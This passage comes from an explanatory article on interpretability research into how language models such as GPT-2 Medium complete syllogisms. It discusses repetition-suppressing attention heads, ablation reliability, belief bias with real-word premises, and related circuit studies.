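Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in the other three sizes of GPT-2, although in the smallest, which does badly at the task, the flow of information to the last token was reversed. In other model families, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B showed patterns compatible with GPT-2 Medium's. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, the suppressing head works at the last token instead of at the position of C. The two smallest Pythia models had no stable pattern. A version of GPT-2 Medium that other researchers had trained further on argumentative texts looked almost the same as the original, so the circuit probably comes from the initial training on ordinary text.

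The evidence from the other models is weaker than the ablation results. For these models, Kim and colleagues report patching experiments and an analysis of one head's weights, but they don't test whether a set of heads is necessary or sufficient. They also picked each model's suppression head by hand, using its patching score and its place in the overall pattern, so it is less surprising that every model appeared to have one.

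The pattern also does not guarantee success. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B both belong to the compatible group, but Pythia-410M gets 99% of the letter syllogisms right and Pythia-1B only 30%. Finding the same mechanism in several models does not show whether it is logical. Ordinary text is repetitive, so different models might all learn to detect repeated words and sometimes avoid them.

### Choosing the term that occurs once

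According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, the circuit that completes "Robert gave a ring to" in GPT-2 Small identifies all the names so far, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. The same procedure completes the syllogism Barbara. The letters before the blank are A, B, B, C and A, so removing the repeated A and B leaves C.

This works for all fifteen valid forms, because the middle term always occurs in both premises and the prompt always repeats the subject. The prompt also supplies the conclusion's quantifier, so the model never has to determine whether "all", "some" or "no" is justified. It also never has to detect that no conclusion follows, because the data contain no invalid arguments.

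At least nine of the syllogism circuit's 14 heads also have a documented role in tasks that require no inference from premises. Besides heads 19.1 and 15.14, the overlap with the name task includes head 14.14, which Merullo and colleagues list in an appendix among the copying heads for that task, and induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9, which they report contribute significantly. In the same appendix, they analyse how GPT-2 Medium completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. Seven of the 14 heads are in the circuit for that task too, including all four that feed head 11.10. Head 11.10 itself isn't among the nine, so it may perform the step most specific to syllogisms.

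One could reply that eliminating the middle term is a real part of syllogistic inference, since a syllogism connects A to C through B, and B then drops out. A mechanism that removes B would carry out that part of the inference, even if the model learned it from repetition in general. Kim and colleagues claim only that the mechanisms do not involve "generalizable and abstract logical primitives".

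The scoring also complicates the logical interpretation, because the answer scored as wrong sometimes follows from the premises too. In Barbara it does, since "all A are B" is the first premise. The same is true of eight of the fifteen forms, including all five for which the circuit is both necessary and sufficient. In Datisi, for example, "some B are A" implies "some A are B". C is still the better completion, because a conclusion should say something new, but on these forms a preference for C over B cannot show that the model distinguishes valid conclusions from invalid ones.

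In the other seven forms, only C follows. The model's accuracy on these ranges from 0.08 to 0.59 and averages 0.32. It is lowest on Cesare. Given "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no A are", the model prefers B 92% of the time, although "no A are B" contradicts the first premise if any As exist.

### What repetition predicts

Avoiding repeated letters would give the right answer on every form, so it cannot by itself explain why the model does so badly on some of them. The missing part of the explanation is the opposing tendency to continue "A are" as it continued before. This can only favour B if the first premise has the form "A are B", as it does in figures 1 and 2. Averaging the published accuracies gives about 0.29 for the eight forms in those figures and about 0.53 for the seven in figures 3 and 4, where the first premise has the form "B are A". (Kim and colleagues do not report these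 averages.)

The two groups also contain different quantifiers, so pairs of forms make a better comparison. "Some A are B" means the same as "some B are A", and "no A are B" the same as "no B are A". Four pairs of forms differ only in this respect:

| Second premise; conclusion | Accuracy with A first in the first premise | Accuracy with B first in the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| All B are C; some A are C | 0.43 (Darii) | 0.84 (Datisi) |
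| No B are C; some A are not C | 0.18 (Ferio) | 0.53 (Ferison) |
| No C are B; some A are not C | 0.09 (Festino) | 0.53 (Fresison) |
| All C are B; no A are C | 0.04 (Camestres) | 0.24 (Camenes) |

Rewording the first premise without changing its meaning raises accuracy by 20 to 44 percentage points. Copying an earlier phrase would produce such differences, but a procedure that used only the logical content of the premises would not.

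The order of the terms in the second premise provides another check. In Barbara, head 11.10 can move information from the second B to C because C comes later, and tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. If the second premise has the form "C are B", the head cannot do this because C comes before the second B. That should matter most when the first premise has biased the model towards predicting B, since the head would otherwise counteract that bias.

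The results fit this prediction. When the first premise is "all A are B", changing the second from "no B are C" to "no C are B" lowers accuracy from 0.59 (Celarent) to 0.08 (Cesare). With "some A are B" as the first premise, the same change lowers accuracy from an already low 0.18 to 0.09. When the first premise has B first, reversing the second does not change accuracy. Ferison and Fresison both score 0.53, and Disamis and Dimaris both score 0.68.

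Four pairs is a small sample, and some results don't fit the copying explanation. In Bocardo, "are not" occurs once before the conclusion and is followed by C, so copying should help the model, but accuracy is only 0.22. The comparisons show that repetition has a large effect on the answer, but they cannot rule out that the model also performs some genuine inference, which phrase copying often outweighs, just as the override account says world knowledge does.

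The circuit is necessary and sufficient for Dimaris, but C comes before the second B in this form, so head 11.10 cannot work as it does in Barbara. Head 19.1 might instead suppress B directly from the last token. The ablations show that the same heads matter for both forms, but they don't establish that the heads perform the same computation.

### A test with an invalid argument

A better test would separate repetition from validity, using a prompt such as "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". B still occurs twice and C once, so a model that discards repeated letters should choose C. But that conclusion doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow that all dogs are cats because both are mammals. A model that follows the logic should choose B, because "all A are B" is the first premise.

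Running GPT-2 Medium on this prompt alone would reveal little. Cesare has its letters in exactly the same places, and the model nearly always chooses B there. It would probably choose B here too, and would be right by accident. The informative experiment compares the two prompts:

- "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no A are" should end in C.
- "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" should not end in C.

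The two prompts differ only in their quantifiers. A model that uses the quantifiers should assign more probability to C in the first prompt and to B in the second, while a model that tracks only the positions and repetitions of letters should respond the same way to both. GPT-2 Medium already fails on the first prompt, so Qwen 2.5, which completes every letter version of Barbara correctly, would be a more informative model to test.

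A test of head 11.10 itself has to keep the letters in Barbara's order. In "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", C no longer follows, since all dogs are animals and some animals are cats, but no dogs are cats. If head 11.10 lowers B as much here as it does in Barbara, it is probably responding to the repetition. The middle-term corruption that Kim and colleagues used cannot show whether the head responds to repetition or validity, because it removes both at once.

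An experiment can also change repetition while keeping validity the same. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports doing this on the name task by adding a sentence that mentioned the correct name again. In a passage where John is about to give something to Mary, for example, "Mary had a good day" was inserted before the final sentence. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The equivalent for Barbara would be an irrelevant premise such as "Some D are C", which would leave the conclusion valid but make C a repeated letter.

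### How far to trust the ablations

The case for the circuit depends on ablation, and ablation results depend on how researchers do it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices they have to make, including whether to remove whole heads or smaller parts, what to replace them with, and whether to remove the circuit or everything outside it. The published methods it compares all differ from one another in at least one of these choices.

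The replacement value matters particularly for syllogisms. In the name task, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, because every original sentence repeats a name and an average over those would preserve that fact. Kim and colleagues do not describe a separate set of prompts for averaging. If they averaged over the syllogisms themselves, the output of an "ablated" induction head could still encode that the second middle term is a repeat, since this is true of every prompt. The sufficiency test would then give the circuit some of the information it is supposed to compute.

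Other heads can also compensate for the ones that researchers remove. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that ablating all the heads that normally copy the correct name reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The paper suggests that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have taught the model to do this. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it across model sizes and families, although the repair is usually incomplete.

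Part of this compensation occurs because some heads lower a word's score when earlier heads have raised it. If the earlier heads stop raising the score, the later heads lower it less, so the final score changes less than expected. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the name task to two such heads.

Compensation makes a component look less important than it is, so it doesn't undermine the finding that removing the syllogism circuit hurts performance on Barbara. But it makes it harder to tell whether the list of heads is complete. The name circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, yet removing some sets of heads had very different effects on the circuit and the full model. The effects differed by up to 3.09 logits, when the full model's score was 3.56. Kim and colleagues don't report searching for such sets in the syllogism circuit.

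Heads with opposite effects cause another problem, since five of the syllogism circuit's heads favour B. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that oppose each other in Pythia models that had to infer a rule from examples. On one task, removing the heads that supported the right answer lowered its score relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing those that opposed it raised that relative score by 0.29. Removing both groups changed almost nothing, so a small total effect can result from two large effects that cancel. Such cancellation may also explain why the circuit is not "necessary" for forms such as Camestres, where the model already prefers B on average and ablating the circuit removes heads that favour B along with those that oppose it.

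Wang also found that, in one case, removing both groups lowered the average score of the right answer but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Setting the supporting heads' output to zero reduced accuracy on all six combinations of model and task, but replacing it with an average (mean ablation) raised accuracy on one of the two kinds of task. The tests of the syllogism circuit rely on an average logit difference and on mean ablation, so their results may not match changes in accuracy, and another type of ablation might give different results.

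### Circuits for propositional logic

Studies of propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "implies", offer better evidence of rule-like mechanisms. They use larger models and tasks that models cannot solve by counting repetitions. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) gave models problems such as "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" After several worked examples, the model has to write a short proof, which here should begin with "A is true".

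The researchers examined how the model chooses the first letter of the proof. A and B each occur once in the rules and once in the facts, so repetition doesn't favour either. The second rule is a distraction, so the model has to find the rule about C, look up the facts about A and B, and pick the letter that is true.

In Google's Gemma-2-9B, Hong and colleagues found four groups of attention heads that correspond to these steps. Heads such as 19.11 attend from the queried letter to the conclusion of the matching rule, with an average attention weight above 85%. Others, such as 23.6, carry this information to the end of the prompt. Heads such as 26.12 then attend to the relevant fact, and heads such as 30.9 attend to the letter that the model should write. The researchers checked these roles by changing one part of the problem at a time, such as the order of the rules or the queried letter.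 They found similar groups in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B.

The model has to use the rule that the question calls for, which is closer to reasoning than suppressing a repeated letter. The evidence that it reads the logical word in the rule is weaker. The two smaller models were less accurate on problems with "and", so the researchers analysed them only on problems with "or". If the word is always "or", a model can look for a true fact without checking which word the rule contains. Only Gemma-2-27B handled both kinds of problem, with 86% accuracy. It also had attention heads that respond to the logical word, though limited computing power meant that the analysis of this model was only partial. Such heads seemed to be absent or unimportant in the 9B model.

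*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 kinds of logical rule in four models (two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B). A typical prompt gives the values of A and B, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks whether C is true. Changing B from false to true reverses the answer while every letter stays in the same place, which is the kind of control the syllogism data lack.

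In all four models, the facts had their main effect in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held when the researchers put the expression before the facts, so it doesn't simply reflect the order of the prompt. They also identified heads that retrieve the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 of these heads reduced the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, whereas ablating heads with no assigned role slightly increased it. The results were less specific in the other model families. In Llama, ablating any of the groups reduced accuracy to about the same level, and in Mistral, ablating even heads with no assigned role seriously impaired performance.

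Neither study shows how a model computes "or" or "not". Hong and colleagues found that most MLP layers had little effect on their task. Chen and colleagues could tell when MLP layers mattered but not what those layers calculated, so the logical operation may take place there. Chen and colleagues also analysed only problems that a model solved correctly both before and after the change to the facts. That was about 75% of the problems for Qwen3 when the facts came first, but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral. Their account therefore doesn't explain what happens inside a model when it gets the logic wrong, as it does when belief bias determines the answer.

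## What happens to the circuit when the terms carry world knowledge?

A syllogism made of letters is neither plausible nor implausible, so the letter experiments cannot show belief bias. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the letters with real words and repeated the ablations. The heads they had found on letters still mattered, but they were no longer enough by themselves on syllogisms with false premises. The researchers concluded that other attention heads, which carry world knowledge, contaminate the circuit. Their results show that GPT-2 Medium relies on more heads, and on knowledge about the subject, when the terms are words. They give much weaker evidence that this knowledge overrides an inference the circuit would otherwise complete.

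### Two sets of real-word syllogisms

Both sets come from GenericsKB, a database of general statements about the world in which each sentence has a truthfulness score between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues chained together sentences of the form "A are B" that had the maximum score, so that the predicate of one was the subject of the next. They dropped any term that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, which kept every prompt at 15 tokens, the same length as the letter prompts.

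Sentences with a perfect truthfulness score can still produce false premises, probably because of the word "all". A general statement allows for exceptions, so most people accept "birds fly" despite penguins, but "all birds fly" is false. The researchers mention this problem, which they call partial inclusion, along with ambiguous syntax. They used GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, to sort the arguments by whether all the premises were true, then checked the result by hand. Each set has 90 arguments. The argument about mortal men is in the true-premise set, and the one about blond pilots is in the false-premise set.

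GPT-4 also judged whether the middle term had the same meaning and grammatical role in both premises. If the term's meaning changes between the premises, the argument can look valid when it isn't. To take an invented example, "all feathers are light" and "all light is energy" do not imply that all feathers are energy. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they discarded the arguments that failed this check or put them in the false-premise set, which would then include arguments that only look valid.

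The word sets also lack the safeguard of rotating every term through all three roles, because swapping words would change which premises are true. The false-premise set has 86 different subjects and 64 different predicates but only 35 different middle terms, compared with 70 in the true-premise set. Each of the 35 therefore appears in two or three prompts on average. If GPT-2 Medium readily predicts a few of these middle terms in any context, they would lower the average logit difference even if belief had no effect.

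### False premises are not the same as conflict

Kim and colleagues call their sets "belief-consistent" and "belief-inconsistent", which suggests that validity and plausibility agree in one and conflict in the other. The true-premise set fits its name, because a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion. The false-premise set fits less consistently, because a valid argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. Whether ordinary knowledge supports the valid conclusion depends on which premise is false, as the table shows. The last two examples are invented.

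| First premise | Second premise | Correct completion | Middle term as completion | Knowledge favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men are humans (true) | All humans are mortal (true) | All men are mortal (true) | All men are humans (true) | Neither |
| All pilots are people (true) | All people are blond (false) | All pilots are blond (false) | All pilots are people (true) | The middle term |
| All pets are dogs (false) | All dogs are animals (true) | All pets are animals (true) | All pets are dogs (false) | The correct predicate |
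| All animals are pets (false) | All pets are dogs (false) | All animals are dogs (false) | All animals are pets (false) | Neither |

World knowledge conflicts with the correct answer only in the argument about pilots. In the one about pets and dogs, a model could ignore the premises, complete the sentence with whatever is true of pets, and be right. The published description doesn't give the proportions of these types in the false-premise set, so a result for the whole set is an average over items on which knowledge may lower accuracy, raise it or have no effect.

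The true-premise set has a related problem. Completing "all men are" with "humans" counts as an error under the scoring rule, but "all men are humans" is true and is one of the premises, so errors on this set cannot be cases of belief overruling logic.

All 180 arguments also have valid forms, although Evans and colleagues found the most bias in people on invalid arguments. The completion task can therefore show at most one part of belief bias, a reluctance to draw valid conclusions that are implausible.

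### The circuit's heads on words

Removing the circuit's heads lowered the average logit difference on both sets, so the circuit is necessary for words as well as letters. Kim and colleagues infer that the logic derived from letter syllogisms "remains essential" when the terms are words. The override account also predicts this drop.

The damage could also come from a general loss of copying. Some of the circuit's heads, such as 15.14, also copy the right word in tasks that have no premises, so removing them would probably harm any completion that takes a word from the prompt. Running the same ablation on real-word prompts that require copying but no inference would show how much of the damage is specific to syllogisms.

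When the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit, the circuit's heads restored much of the original performance on true premises. On false premises, the logit difference rose as the researchers switched these heads back on, but it never reached the whole model's level. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that belief biases in other attention heads "may play an important role".

The failure to recover shows that heads outside the circuit matter on false premises, and that on balance they helped GPT-2 Medium to prefer the correct predicate. This is unexpected, because these were the items where those heads were supposed to interfere with a sound inference. If they had only interfered, the isolated circuit should have matched or beaten the whole model once they were ablated, but it did worse.

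### Changing the subject

Kim and colleagues also looked for the influence of knowledge by changing the subject of the argument. In Barbara, the choice between the predicate and the middle term shouldn't depend on the subject. If all people are blond, the argument leads to "blond" whether it is about pilots or teachers. A change in the model's preference would mean that something about the particular subject affects the answer. The researchers measured the loss as

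$$D = \delta(s, m, p) - \delta(s', m, p)$$

where δ is again the logit difference between p and m, and s′ is the replacement for the subject s. With words, D was 0.66 ± 1.27, and with letters it was 0.00 ± 0.64. Kim and colleagues do not specify whether the figure for words covers one of the word sets or both.

The loss with words is reported as a 299.96% change from the baseline, a percentage that is so large mainly because the baseline is small. Dividing the loss of 0.66 by 2.9996 gives an original logit difference of about 0.22, which makes the correct predicate about 1.25 times as probable as the middle term. After the subject changes, the difference is about −0.44, which makes the middle term about 1.55 times as probable as the correct predicate.

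The effect is probably real. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 90 prompts, the average loss with words is about five standard errors from zero. The effect also varies widely between prompts. If the values are normally distributed, changing the subject strengthened the preference for the correct word in about three prompts out of ten.

The comparison with letters is less telling than it looks, because the average for letters would be close to zero in any model. A prompt with random letters is still a prompt with random letters after one of them changes. If the original subject and its replacement both come at random from the same pool, independently of the other terms, then

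$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s, m, p)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s', m, p)]$$

and the expected value of D is zero, even if the model's answer depends heavily on the subject. The spread is a better guide to that dependence. At 0.64, it shows that changing the subject letter does move the answer in individual prompts, and the corresponding figure for words is about twice as large.

Words behave differently on average because their subjects are not chosen at random. The prompt contains "men" because the database contains "men are humans", and replacing the subject may break that connection. The loss of 0.66 therefore indicates that GPT-2 Medium uses associations between the subject and the other terms, which is good evidence that its completions depend on content.

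However, the associations seem to help. The original subject raised the score of the correct predicate relative to the middle term, and removing it made the model worse. That makes sense for an argument about men and mortality, since the model may have learned from ordinary text that men are mortal. In the argument about pilots, though, knowledge about pilots should favour "people" over "blond", so belief bias predicts that a new subject without that association would improve the answer. Separate figures for the two sets would show whether this happens.

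Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to "additional attention heads", but their experiment does not show which heads are responsible. Although they call the method activation patching, D compares only the outputs of a clean run and a corrupted run. Some head must carry information about the subject to the last token, but it could be one already in the circuit, such as head 19.1, which attends to both the subject and the second middle term.

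### Accuracy on words in other models

Kim and colleagues also report how often seven other models prefer the correct predicate to the middle term. The table's last column is accuracy on true premises minus accuracy on false premises, in percentage points.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −9 |
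| Pythia-410M | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.51 | −11 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 | −12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.70 | +11 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | +6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | +9 |

Llama and the two Qwen models score higher on true premises, but Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B score 11 and 12 points higher on false ones. This is evidence that false premises don't reliably interfere with inference, because if they did, every model that can do the task should score higher on true premises. The two Pythia models have the same pattern of suppression and information flow as GPT-2 Medium, so their results are relevant to the claim about its circuit.

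The composition of the sets might explain the reversal. With true premises, the middle term is always a true completion, and it also continues a phrase the model has just read. The false-premise set can include arguments like the one about pets and dogs, where the middle term is a false completion and knowledge favours the correct answer. A model with a strong tendency to repeat the first premise might do better on false premises because its knowledge counteracts the repetition. Checking this would require the accuracy on each type of argument.

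The differences in the table could also be due to chance. With 90 arguments in each set, most of the differences, including those for Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama, are between 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, and only the one for Qwen 2.5 1.5B exceeds two. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence that false premises either help or hurt the models' performance.

The drop from letters to words is much clearer in some models. Pythia-410M gets 99% of the letter syllogisms right but only 40% of those with true premises, where plausibility and validity agree. Llama loses 19 points between letters and true premises, and a further 11 between true and false premises. For these two models, switching from letters to words reduces accuracy more than making the premises false does. A theory of belief bias has to separate these two effects, and comparing letters with false premises mixes them.

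### Why the isolated circuit might fall short

Kim and colleagues do not test why the circuit alone is insufficient on false premises. Interference from belief-carrying heads is hard to reconcile with the result, but the experiment's design allows several other explanations.

Heads outside the circuit may help the model process words even if it doesn't need them for letters. To complete the argument about pilots, the model has to bring "blond" to the last token, and the heads that copy an adjective or a plural noun may differ from those that copy a capital letter. The researchers selected the heads that carry terms to the last token by their effect on letter prompts, so they would have missed a head that copies only words. When they applied the same selection method to words, they found "a more complex and noisy pattern", but they do not list the heads that stood out. Adding those heads to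 the circuit and repeating the sufficiency test would show whether they are what the circuit lacks.

World knowledge also remains when the GPT-2 Medium circuit is isolated, because the MLP layers keep running. An MLP layer can add facts about people to the vector at "people", and the circuit's copying heads can then carry those facts to the last token. This can't fully explain why the isolated circuit does worse than the intact model, since the same MLP layers run in both. But heads outside the circuit might normally counteract the influence of that knowledge, and ablating them would remove this effect.

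Another possibility is that the circuit fits letters better than words. An earlier version of the paper, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), has an appendix of patching results for words, which the published version omits. Even in the earlier version, the grid showing what head 11.10 suppresses covers only capital letters. The head may suppress "people" as strongly as it suppresses B, and a larger grid could confirm this directly from the model's weights.

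The circuit works with numbers and partly works with true premises, which is evidence against a narrow specialisation in letters. But world knowledge is most likely to help when the premises are true. If the copying heads also carry an association between men and mortality, the isolated circuit could recover on that argument without relying only on the suppression of "humans". Its better performance on true premises may therefore partly reflect world knowledge rather than transfer of the letter mechanism.

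Mean ablation could also contribute to the difference between the sets. If the researchers averaged each head's output over the false-premise prompts, the average would contain traces of the most common middle terms. An ablated head that normally copies the middle term would then still slightly boost a common one in every prompt. With 35 middle terms and 64 predicates, this would tend to push the model toward the wrong answer, though the effect would be small unless a few words account for a large share of the prompts.

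Syllogisms made of random, unrelated nouns would help to separate these explanations. In "All rivers are chairs. All chairs are lamps. Therefore, all rivers are", the terms are ordinary words, but nothing in common knowledge favours "lamps" over "chairs". The nouns could also rotate through all three roles, as the letters did. If the circuit were still insufficient, its failure on false premises would have more to do with the use of words as terms than with beliefs about what they describe.

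### What the contamination claim still needs

Kim and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in one heading, where belief biases "corrupt reasoning mechanisms", than in the introduction, where they only "might contaminate" the circuit. The experiments support contamination in a weak sense, that the model uses additional heads and some world knowledge when it completes syllogisms made of words. The stronger sense, that those heads spoil an otherwise correct inference, requires evidence that the model would do better without them.

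A direct test would ablate only the heads that influence the model's answers when premises are false but not when the terms are letters. This should raise accuracy on arguments like the one about pilots and leave accuracy on letters unchanged. Kim and colleagues do not name the interfering heads or run this test, although other researchers have since removed individual heads from larger models.

The stronger reading nevertheless appears in later work. *FregeLogic at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, which describes a hybrid system for judging the validity of syllogisms, cites the contamination as "mechanistic evidence for content effects" and as a reason for using formal verification. A formal verifier is useful because it checks an argument's form regardless of whether the content is believable. The behavioural evidence of belief bias is enough to justify using one, whether or not GPT-2 Medium contains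 heads that corrupt its reasoning.

### Does the contamination grow with model size?

Kim and colleagues suggest that world knowledge interferes more in larger models. When they repeated the patching experiments on the other sizes of GPT-2, the contributions of individual attention heads were more complex in larger models. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, was less accurate when the terms were letters but more accurate when they were words, so it may have relied more on world knowledge about the terms.

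The patching results are poor evidence for this explanation because they come from letter prompts, which involve no relevant world knowledge that could interfere. Size alone could produce the same pattern, since GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, compared with 384 in GPT-2 Medium, and can spread the same work over more of them. The claim of greater complexity also rests on how the patching charts look. A number, such as the share of the total effect due to the ten strongest heads, would make the models easier to compare.

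The other model families don't show the trade-off between letters and words either. Pythia-1B is less accurate than Pythia-410M on letters and on both word sets. The two Qwen models complete every letter syllogism correctly, and the larger one is 3 points better on true premises and no worse on false ones. To connect diffuse patterns with knowledge, researchers would have to patch each model on both letters and words and show that the patterns on words spread out more as models grow.

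## Which attention heads respond to content and which to form?

Kim and colleagues suspect that some attention heads interfere with GPT-2 Medium's inference, but they don't identify which. One way to look for such heads is to change a problem's content and structure separately and see which heads respond to each change. Studdiford and Lupyan did this in 15 open models, using questions about everyday events. The content-sensitive heads contributed most to making the models' answers resemble people's, but removing them did not make the models better at following a problem's structure.

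### How the heads were scored

The test has 433 short prompts, each with a blank and two possible completions. They cover 11 kinds of situation, such as directions, positions and changes of state. Some ask for the outcome of an event and others for its cause. In one prompt, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of him. (It is still north.)

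People answered 71% of the questions correctly on average. Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, answered 61% correctly, but the same kinds of question were difficult for both. Its average scores on the 22 combinations of situation and question type correlated with people's at 0.89. Studdiford and Lupyan chose it for their main analysis because its answers matched the human data best.

They wrote six variants of each prompt. Three change something that should reverse the answer, such as "north" to "south". The other three change something that should make no difference, such as "painting" to "vase". The researchers then patched each head's output on a variant into the run on the original prompt. The effect is

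$$\Delta = \text{LD}(\text{original}) - \text{LD}(\text{original, with the head's output from the variant})$$

where LD is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect completions. Averaging Δ over the answer-changing variants gives a head's abstraction score, and averaging it over the others gives its content score. To cover more models, Studdiford and Lupyan estimated these effects from what each head adds directly to the logits. This estimate ignores a head's influence on later heads, although it agreed closely with the results of actually removing single heads.

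### Are there two kinds of head?

The two groups of heads come from a single ranking by content score minus abstraction score. The top k heads are the "content-sensitive" group and the bottom k are the "abstraction-sensitive" group. This method prevents the groups from overlapping even if most heads respond to both content and structure, so the lack of overlap isn't a finding about the models. At the largest k used, half of all the heads, every head in the model belongs to one group or the other.

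There is some evidence that content-sensitive heads differ from form-sensitive ones. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and removing them has different effects from removing form-sensitive heads. But showing that the two are separate populations would require plotting each head's content score against its form score and finding few heads that score high on both.

Another difficulty is that the published formulas don't use absolute values. If the researchers applied them as written, a head that responds strongly to structure but favours the wrong answer would have a negative abstraction score. Subtracting that score would move the head up the ranking, so it could count as content-sensitive even if changes of content didn't affect it.

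"Abstraction" also has a loose meaning here, since an abstraction-sensitive head responds to whatever determines the answer, which may or may not be a logical relation. In one prompt, a wine glass on a table falls over, and the model has to identify where the wine spills. The answer-changing variants change one noun, putting the glass on the floor, a shelf or a counter, so a head that merely copies the location into the answer would get a high abstraction score. So would a head that copies "north" in the prompt about the painting.

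### What happens when each group is removed

Studdiford and Lupyan set the outputs of the top k heads of each kind to zero, for values of k from zero to half of all heads. For comparison, they also removed k heads chosen at random from outside both groups and averaged the results over five selections. After each removal, they measured the model's average logit difference, their measure of accuracy, and the correlation between its logit differences and human accuracy on the same prompts.

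They repeated the experiment on 96 more prompts, which vary only one noun within six scenarios. Some of these changes had a large effect on people's answers. When coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee gets colder. Fewer than 1% said this about stew in the same scenario.

The table compares removing content-sensitive heads with the other two kinds of removal, averaged over the values of k. A negative number means removing content-sensitive heads did more damage.

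| Models and prompts | Measure | Compared with removing abstraction-sensitive heads | Compared with removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, 433 prompts | Agreement with people (correlation) | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| 15 models, 433 prompts | Agreement with people (correlation) | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 96 prompts | Agreement with people (correlation) | −0.45 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 433 prompts | Accuracy (logits) | −0.42 | +0.65 |
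| 15 models, 433 prompts | Accuracy (logits) | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 96 prompts | Accuracy (logits) | −3.19 | +3.40 |

Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the models' agreement with people's answers in every comparison, and in Gemma, removing only a few was enough to reduce it. On the 433 prompts, removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced agreement about as much as removing random ones.

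Lower agreement with people could mean that a model has stopped making human errors or that it has stopped working properly. Accuracy helps distinguish the two. If content-sensitive heads were overriding a sound inference, removing them should leave a model more accurate than removing the heads that track structure. In all three comparisons, it left the model less accurate. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, so these models seem to have become worse at the task rather than more formal in their reasoning.

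The comparison with random heads is less clear for Gemma. If the published accuracy tables code the comparison the same way as the agreement tables, the effect is reversed, and removing content-sensitive heads did less damage than removing random ones, particularly on the 96 prompts. Many of these prompts resemble conflict items, because a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. The smaller damage could be a sign of override, but removing abstraction-sensitive heads did even less damage, which the override account doesn't predict.

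The choice of random heads may explain the reversal. They come from the middle of the ranking, which contains heads that do little and heads that respond strongly to both content and structure. Removing the second kind could be especially harmful. The random comparison also can't work as described once k exceeds a third of all heads, because fewer than k heads then remain outside the two groups.

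### Why everyday questions are a different test

Even a cleaner result would be weak evidence about syllogisms, because the everyday questions require world knowledge. The form of "the soup is on the table" doesn't imply that soup cools down, so a head that supplies this fact helps the model, and removing it should lower accuracy. In a syllogism, the premises contain everything needed to judge validity, so a head that supplies facts about the world can help only by accident.

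Studdiford and Lupyan also distinguish their questions from tasks that abstract logical inference can solve. Their results therefore count against a general claim that content-sensitive heads corrupt reasoning, but they don't test the override account on syllogisms, where its prediction is clearest. That test would require sorting the heads using two sets of syllogism variants, one that changes validity and one that changes plausibility, and then measuring accuracy on conflict items after removing each group of heads.

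### When a fact conflicts with the prompt

Earlier research had more success in finding heads that determine whether a model follows its prompt or a fact it learned in training when the two conflict. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The model can answer London, as the prompt states, or Warsaw, which it has memorised.

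"Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models" tested Pythia-1.4B on prompts that gave the wrong capital for a country, and found a "memory head", 15.7, that raised the logit of the memorised city relative to the city in the prompt. Multiplying this head's value vectors by a negative number raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% across 62,992 prompts, and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. These figures overstate how much the intact model depends on the head, because a negative multiplier makes the head suppress the memorised answer instead of only removing its support for it.

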